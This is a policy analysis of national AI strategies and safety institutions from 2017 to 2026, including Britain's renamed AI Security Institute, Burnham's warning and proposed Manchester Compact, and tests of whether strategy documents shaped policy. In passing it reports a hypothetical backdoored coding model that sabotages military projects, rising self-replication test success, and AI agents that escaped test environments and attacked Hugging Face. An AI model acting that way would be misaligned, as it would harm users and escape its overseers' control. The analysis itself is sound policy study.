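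A company that downloads a Chinese model's weights and runs them on its own servers does not send its customers' data to China, but the model could still contain a backdoor. A coding model, for example, might write a hidden flaw whenever it detects a military project. Such a backdoor is very hard to find by testing, because the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger. The model may also have weak safeguards, which CAISI had measured in DeepSeek's models, and the company would depend on a supplier that might stop releasing new versions.

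The chairs located the danger in a hostile state, but much of the behaviour they described was American companies choosing a cheaper product. Banning federal contractors from using that product addresses the choice directly, but does nothing about criminals, who can download the same weights. The ban is not yet law. It is proposed in a legislative report by the majority's own chairs, so it has better prospects than most proposals, and it agrees with the 2025 action plan, which also promoted American open models. The main obstacle is cost, because a ban would make contractors pay more if American companies cannot offer something nearly as cheap.

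### Britain's plan for growth

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the British Labour government, had commissioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, to write an *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. It appeared on 13 January 2025, and ministers agreed the same day to take forward all 50 recommendations. Like the Hall and Pesenti review of 2017, which was also commissioned, it recommended what ministers already wanted to pursue.

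Clifford wrote mostly about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. He wanted Britain to increase its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. He stressed the danger that Britain would become an "AI taker", using systems that other countries build and control, much as Villani had feared for France.

His proposals on regulation address a kind of institutional failure that the Trump administration also complained about. He praised Britain's light rules and wanted regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI to grow. If they did too little, he suggested that ministers consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials of AI products and override the rules of individual sectors. That might bring a useful medical device into use sooner, but it would also remove a check when the regulator that knows the sector has doubts.

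The plan recommended that the government continue to support and expand the AI Safety Institute, including its basic research on safety. It therefore covered loss of control through an existing institution, without making an argument about it.

### A new name for the institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect work on serious risks with security implications. The government's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people who want to do harm. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office.

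Ministers said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", although bias had been on its list of things to test for in 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, criticised the omission. The government could reply that equality law and existing regulators already cover biased hiring tools, and that few organisations can test whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. But those regulators often lack the technical staff to examine a large model, and the government's institute had such staff.

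Kyle also insisted that the AI Security Institute's work would not change, and on loss of control he was largely right. The institute published a set of tests for self-replication in April 2025, and its research agenda the next month included autonomous systems, control and alignment. It later reported more than £15 million in grants for research into solutions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best models' success on tests of self-replication had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests cover separate steps, such as renting a server or copying weights to it, in simplified conditions. Passing most of them does not mean that a model could survive on the open internet, but two years earlier the British government could find no sign of a capability for self-replication.

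The British institute's staff also kept the word "safety", describing themselves as the largest government team in the world working on "AI safety and security research". The two renamings had different effects, which the press releases alone did not show. Lutnick changed the American institute's tasks along with its name, while Kyle changed the British institute's name, removed one subject and left the research on control mostly unchanged.

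Political convenience was probably part of the reason. The word "security" was easier to defend in Washington, where "safety" had come to suggest censorship, and it suited a government that wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. The institute could also get access to unreleased models only if the companies cooperated voluntarily, so ministers had a reason to avoid a public quarrel over those models.

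Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, described a different worry in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Leung lost sleep over how fast the technology was moving compared with the governments that have to respond to it. This worry locates much of the danger in public institutions, including the British government, where Leung also advised the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI.

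### The warning of November 2026

In 2024 Labour promised requirements for the most powerful AI models, but two years later it had still not introduced them. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The next push for regulation came from inside the government.

In a letter of 29 November, the AI Security Institute briefed Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. It reported that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, which had brought "recursive" self-improvement without human involvement much closer in recent months. The institute's staff believed that AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They judged that current safety techniques have "significant limitations"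 and that there is "no reliable evidence" the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The institute reported that evidence was missing, not that the techniques would fail. How alarming that is depends on whether danger or safety has to be proven. A government that requires proof of danger before it acts could read the letter and wait. One that requires proof of safety before AI can be sold, as with new aircraft, would see a strong reason to intervene. In 2023 British officials had called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical and argued only for more research. After three years of testing, they were still uncertain but rated the risk higher.

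Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the world was near a tipping point. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

Burnham had spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, both of whom Rishi Sunak had met before creating the institute in 2023. Company leaders have an interest in how a prime minister sees their products, so it is fair to be wary of their warnings. In 2026, though, Burnham could compare what they told him with the findings of the institute, a public body that had spent three years testing the models itself.

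### The proposed Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain chairs it in 2027. He set out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
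- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept away from "bad actors".

The first guardrail is about autonomous systems, the next two are about institutions, and the last includes misuse. The wording on control is more precise than the "unintended issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration. To "step in", people need a way to notice the problem and a way to stop the system, and an evaluator can test both. The institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December.

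The compact is so far a proposal by one government, with no legal status, agreed text or signatories. Even if the G20 adopts it, a compact of this kind would normally be a political promise that countries carry out through their own laws. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long.

American support is doubtful. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the same article. Yet the White House accord already includes monitoring for alignment, outside audits and reports on problems. American officials might accept similar language more readily from companies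 than from a group of governments.

Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill. The argument for this order is that most leading developers are American and could avoid a strict British law by releasing their models elsewhere first. But Parliament could take a small step in the meantime by giving the institute a legal right to test models that companies offer or develop in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. A government that already required such tests at home would also be better placed to ask the G20 for them.

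### A cyberattack in the same argument

Burnham supported his warning by citing a cyberattack that had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. His office wrote, a little more carefully, that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI.

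An attack by people using AI tools is misuse, and doesn't by itself show whether a system would resist its makers. The two dangers share a capability, since in 2023 British officials listed hacking skill among the things a system would need to escape human control. The attack is therefore some evidence that AI can hack, but not that it is inclined to do so on its own. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests would have been the better example, because they chose targets that nobody had given them.

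Better cyber defences would help against both criminals and escaped AI agents, and the British government directed its funding and legislation towards them. The latest budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, with no published breakdown. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As drafted, it would not cover government departments like the one that had just been attacked, and ministers promised only to review whether it should.

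The bill places duties on organisations that might be hacked. A developer whose model shows signs of evading oversight would have no duty to tell the British government, unless the incident also disrupted a service the bill covers. To learn of such cases, Burnham was relying on the companies' goodwill and on a compact that no other country had yet signed.

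## Did the documents shape the safety policy that followed?

On the available evidence, the strategy documents influenced what governments wrote into their rules more than when they acted or how much they spent. Officials in all five jurisdictions described dangers from AI, and their governments later acted against at least some of them, but that sequence doesn't show that the descriptions influenced the response. Ministers may have acted because a new model alarmed them, or published a strategy to justify decisions they had already made.

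One reason to expect a larger effect is Oldenburg and Papyshev's argument that stories about AI risk narrow the policies people consider. For example, someone who expects catastrophe asks for central control, while someone who expects abundance asks for deregulation. But they based this on three manifestos, one each from a research institute worried about extinction, a technology investor and a group of critical scholars. No government wrote any of them, so the argument still needs evidence from particular policies.

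### Four tests of influence

A document probably influenced a later policy if it passes four tests:

1. **The document came first.** It has to predate the work on the policy as well as the policy's publication.
2. **The instrument fits the danger.** A supercomputer, for instance, does little about biased hiring tools.
3. **Officials or legal texts cite the document.**
4. **No rival cause explains the policy as well.**

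The first test is harder to pass than it looks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found American measures that took up to 664 days to get from proposal to enactment, so a law that appears a few months after a report was probably already in progress. Citations are imperfect evidence because officials can absorb an idea without crediting it, or cite a respected report to lend authority to a decision they made for other reasons. The fourth test matters most, and it always involves some guesswork about what would have happened without the document.

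| Document and later policy | Came first? | Instrument fits? | Cited? | No rival cause? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: 2021 strategy; 2023 Taskforce and institute | Yes | Partly | Apparently not | Fails | Little influence |
| United States: 2022 *Blueprint*; 2024 rules for federal agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly passes | Shaped the content |
| EU: 2019 ethics guidelines; 2021 AI Act proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly passes | Shaped the content |
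| China: 2017 plan; 2022–2023 rules on algorithms and generative AI | Partly | Partly | No | Fails | Little influence |
| France: 2018 Villani report; spending and safeguards up to 2022 | Yes | Only for dependence | Yes | Partly passes | Shaped research spending, but few safeguards |

#### Britain

In their September 2021 AI strategy, British ministers promised to assess long-term AI risks and work out how to prevent catastrophic ones. By the end of 2023 they had an institute that tested models for some of those risks. This sequence might suggest that the strategy led to the institute, but it isn't enough to show that it did.

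Events between the government's 2021 commitment and the institute's creation suggest that one did not lead to the other. For 18 months, the government seems to have set up no dedicated body or budget, and its March 2023 white paper mentioned existential risk only briefly, in a text box. The written commitment stayed the same that spring, but GPT-4 was released and more prominent people began warning about the technology. Ministers then presented the institute as the Taskforce's successor and justified it by the pace of frontier AI, apparently without relying on the 2021 actions.

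When ministers announced the Taskforce's £100 million in April 2023, they emphasised building British capability in large models and spreading the use of safe ones. The money was not originally a response to loss of control, but the Taskforce turned towards extreme risks over the following months.

A government evidently didn't need an earlier strategy on AGI to create an AI testing institute. In 2016 the White House advised that fears of superintelligence should have little impact on policy, and it never gave preparation for AGI the prominence it had in the British strategy. Yet it announced its own testing institute in the same week that Britain launched one.

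The 2021 strategy may still have helped a little. Civil servants who wanted to work on AGI could point to a published commitment, and this might partly explain why Britain's institute received so much more money than the American one. There is no public evidence for this, however. ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 would probably have led to the institute even without the strategy, while little in the record of the previous 18 months suggests that the strategy would have led to one without ChatGPT.

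#### The United States

The non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* helped shape binding rules for federal agencies. Biden's order of October 2023 told the White House budget office to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. The order described some of these as "derived from" the *Blueprint* and NIST's risk management framework. They included telling people that an agency is using AI, checking for discrimination, monitoring the system and letting people appeal to a human. The budget office made such practices compulsory for agencies in March 2024.

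The *Blueprint* explains the memorandum's particular list of practices much better than the other possible causes do. Some kind of memorandum would have appeared anyway, because Congress had required the budget office in 2020 to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The same administration wrote the *Blueprint* and the order, so its interest in civil rights could explain both. Trump's budget office kept many of the practices in 2025, so by then they had support from officials with no loyalty to the *Blueprint*.

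The national security commission's case is weaker, even though far more money followed its report, because Congress had already authorised the chip subsidies.

#### The European Union

The EU's ethics guidelines are the clearest example of influence. In the memorandum accompanying its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission wrote that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Human oversight, data governance, transparency and technical robustness appear in both the guidelines and the proposal. The final AI Act also refers to the guidelines in a recital.

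Von der Leyen's promise to legislate largely explains the proposal's timing, and the EU's tradition of product safety law explains the CE marks and companies' checks on their own products. Neither would have produced quite this list of requirements. Environmental well-being was one of the group's seven requirements, but the Commission left it to voluntary codes.

The guidelines also influenced policy only on the dangers that the group had worked out in detail. Loss of control entered the law only after ChatGPT's release, through rules that draw little on the guidelines.

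#### China

The State Council's 2017 plan called for AI regulations by 2025, and binding rules followed. But these rules developed mostly from older internet controls, and the internet regulator cited cybersecurity and data laws as their basis.

The evidence that the plan shaped the 2021 ethical norms is much stronger, because the committee that wrote them said it was carrying out the plan, though the norms are only guidance. The plan therefore had the most influence where the science ministry, which was responsible for it, controlled the drafting, and the least where a more powerful regulator controlled it.

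#### France

Villani's report proposed both reducing France's dependence on foreign technology and making algorithms accountable. Ministers paid for the research institutes and the supercomputer but never legislated for audits of algorithms. The report's prestige can't explain the difference, because both sets of proposals came from the same report. More likely, ministers chose what they already wanted and could start quickly.

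Villani still seems to have influenced how France spent the research money, since the four institutes resemble the network he proposed. The main sign of his influence on safeguards is the digital ethics committee.

### What the rival causes explain

#### New capabilities and new governments

Leaps in AI capability best explain when governments acted on loss of control. Before ChatGPT, none of the five jurisdictions had a binding rule or a well-funded body to address that risk. Within about 13 months of ChatGPT's release, Britain and the United States had announced institutes, and EU negotiators had agreed on duties for the most capable models. Chinese standards writers followed in 2024. These governments had published very different documents beforehand, so the documents explain the timing less well than advances that all of them saw at the same time.

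The same thing happened after AI agents escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026. Within five months Trump had signed an accord with AI companies, Macron had launched the Paris Call and Burnham had proposed an international compact.

AI capability is a much worse explanation for what governments chose to do. French and British ministers could see the same chatbots in 2023, but the French fought binding rules for models. AI kept improving through 2024, yet in January 2025 Trump abolished the requirement to report large training runs.

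Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, before any new finding about AI could have influenced him. This is the best evidence that changes of government caused changes in policy. In Britain, however, Labour kept the institute it inherited from Sunak and most of its research on control. France moved from opposing model rules to signing the Paris Call while Macron remained president. Elections probably matter more in the United States partly because Biden acted through an executive order, which a successor can cancel alone. EU leaders who want to weaken the AI Act have to pass another law.

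#### Legal powers and industry interests

A government's legal powers affect what kind of instrument it uses, as the EU showed when it relied on its internal market powers. Hung and colleagues found a related pattern in American documents, which were more likely to give operational detail on risks that fit established areas of regulation, such as privacy and system security. Officials can adapt existing rules to those risks, but they have no rule to adapt for a system that resists shutdown. Still, the EU's legal powers limited its choices without determining them, since the same treaty article supported both the 2021 proposal and the later rules for general models.

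Industry pushed in different directions. Mistral had an interest in lighter rules for models, while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publicly warned of the risk of extinction from AI before Sunak announced his summit. Access to officials is easier to measure than influence. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counted 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee on AI, of whom 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

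There is also evidence that governments did not simply copy companies' concerns. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares eight government policies with 16 company policies. Biden's order covered using AI to disempower workers, but none of the company policies did. Only DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese companies, had policies that covered disrupting social order. Chinese regulations also cover this, so in this case the state probably influenced the companies.

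#### Rivalry and borrowed wording

Competition between states explains a large part of the spending. Chatham House links American restrictions on chips, and the $500 billion Stargate project to build AI infrastructure, to a strategy of staying ahead of China. It says China's approach focuses on regime stability, public safety and control over data and models. Competition could also explain why governments hesitate to restrict their own developers. It explains much less well why Britain tests models for self-replication, or why the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration.

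Governments also borrow each other's wording, so similar language is weak evidence that they reached the same view independently. The EU borrowed wording from the Bletchley Declaration, and Chinese standards writers from Biden's order.

Borrowing is still a form of influence, even across borders. The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" appeared in EU law within a year, though only in a recital, while Britain had passed no general AI law.

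### What larger comparisons add

Anyone can pick five cases that suit an argument. Researchers have reduced this problem by comparing large numbers of documents, but they mostly measured what governments wrote rather than what effect it had.

#### American federal documents

Hung and colleagues studied 684 proposed and enacted American federal documents on AI whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each of 24 risks from the MIT taxonomy as absent, briefly mentioned or well covered in each document. To count as well covered, a risk had to be addressed by explicit measures with clear procedures. The table shows some of the results.

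| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it well |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1 |

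AI pursuing its own goals appeared in under 6% of the documents and was covered well in 1.5%. These figures fit the impression that American officials worried much more about attackers and weak institutions than about this risk. They are weak evidence of influence, because Hung and colleagues gave every document the same weight, so Biden's order counted no more than a narrow bill that never passed.

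The total of 38 is also probably too low as a measure of everything the British government meant by loss of control in 2023. The taxonomy puts the gradual surrender of decisions to machines under loss of human agency, which 64 documents mentioned, and its category for dangerous capabilities covers misaligned systems as well as malicious people. Adding the figures together would exaggerate the total, because some documents appear in more than one category.

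The MIT AI Risk Repository warned that language models tend to over-credit governance language. This error works in the opposite direction and could especially inflate the figure for governance failure. Before the full analysis, researchers had compared the models with human reviewers on only six documents, a fairly thin check for a corpus of this size. The figures are good enough to show that uncontrolled AI was a minor subject, but small differences between the figures for each risk mean little.

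#### State committees

Migineishvili and colleagues read reports by AI committees in 18 American states and compared them with the research literature in the MIT repository. They counted any explicit mention of a risk, however brief. Even so, none of the reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, while 48% of the literature did. Half of the reports mentioned AI performing worse for some groups, compared with 17% of the literature. The comparison is a little unfair, because the repository's team chose literature that catalogued risks, whereas many committees were asked about jobs and public services.

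For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, the paper gives 16% in a table and 13% in the text. Three reports out of 18 would be just under 17%, so the table is probably right.

The study also stopped searching in a state once it had found one relevant committee there. For California it used a 2023 report on generative AI, and so missed the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a bill on frontier models in September 2024. That group discussed loss of control in its report of June 2025. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill that refers to the group's recommendations and counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk.

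The Californian case resembles the American and European ones. Legislators had wanted a law before the experts met, so the report wasn't the reason they acted. It probably helped move the law towards published safety frameworks and incident reports, which the experts favoured, and away from the heavier liability in the vetoed bill.

Migineishvili and colleagues also cite a finding by Parinandi and others that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. This is closer to a test of influence than counting risks is, but legislators who already want to regulate AI may be more likely to set up a committee.

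#### Rules in the EU, the United States and China

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* covers two EU laws, Biden's executive order and five Chinese rules or standards. Based on a manual, line-by-line reading, it groups the risks in these documents and the company policies into 45 categories containing 314 specific risks. The EU and China each covered 23 of the 45 categories. The paper gives the American figure as 20 in one place and 16 in another, and it puts the number of categories shared by all three at seven but lists ten, so its exact totals need some caution.

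Its most useful result is the gap between the dangers the EU named and those it regulated. The EU's count fell from 23 to seven when it included only prohibited and high-risk uses with mandatory requirements under the AI Act. The lower count seems to leave out the Act's binding duties on models with systemic risk, which address loss of control, and so to understate what the law requires. Even so, treating every danger in the recitals as a legal commitment would greatly overestimate the law's reach.

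#### National strategies as predictions

If strategies shape policy, their emphasis should give some clue to the rules that follow. In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) coded 1,829 measures in the strategies that 22 countries and the EU had published by the end of 2020. More than half involved money. Only 158 were laws or other binding rules, and about a fifth of all measures referred to responsible AI.

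Djeffal and colleagues then scored each strategy from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to four types of state. The EU scored 0.51 as a "regulatory state", which relies on laws and oversight bodies, and they considered a score that low unstable. A few months later, the Commission proposed the AI Act. China's score of 0.75 fitted its later rules much better. They did not study implementation, and they accept that their results may show how governments picture themselves.

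Another analysis used hand coding and a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, to sort 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 by whether they mainly emphasised developing, controlling or promoting AI. Most EU countries' strategies emphasised control, which was a better guide to the AI Act. China's emphasised development, although China was about to introduce binding rules, and Britain's emphasised promotion. None of the 13 government functions in the analysis concerned uncontrolled AI, so it could not have picked up the British strategy's mention of that risk, the one feature that later looked important.

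*How countries write their AI futures* (Antoine and Chalmers, LSE Business Review, May 2026) compared the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, including ethics, growth and public services. It found four clusters that did not match the usual blocs. China was grouped with India and Japan, and the United States with Britain, Italy and Sweden. France and Germany were in a different cluster from Italy and Sweden, yet the EU's AI Act applies in all four. A national strategy is a poor guide to safety rules when another level of government makes them.

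Antoine and Chalmers also point out that the American position on their map depends on the choice of document. They used the 2025 action plan, but the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere.

Two other comparisons examine how governments build their strategies. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) rated plans as high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) examines whether the goals in 15 to 20 strategies match their instruments. This is close to the second test of influence, but a strategy can have matching goals and instruments and still never be funded.

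#### What a count leaves out

A government can mention a danger without making it a priority, as Britain did in its 2021 strategy. It can also act on a danger it rarely writes about, through general laws that collections of AI documents exclude or through classified work that researchers never see.

Translation is another problem. Words such as *anquan* are ambiguous, and the analysis of 31 strategies left out seven countries whose strategies the researchers could not find in English.

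Risks with more than one cause are harder still to classify. Some schemes make a coder choose a single cause, while Migineishvili and colleagues allowed a risk to have several labels. If an official report described the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a coder who had to choose one cause could blame either the agents or the company that failed to contain them, but would have to leave out the other. With several labels, the report would add one to the totals for security weaknesses, dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals. A researcher would still have to read the government's recommendations and check what it later funded or enforced to find out which of these it intended to address.
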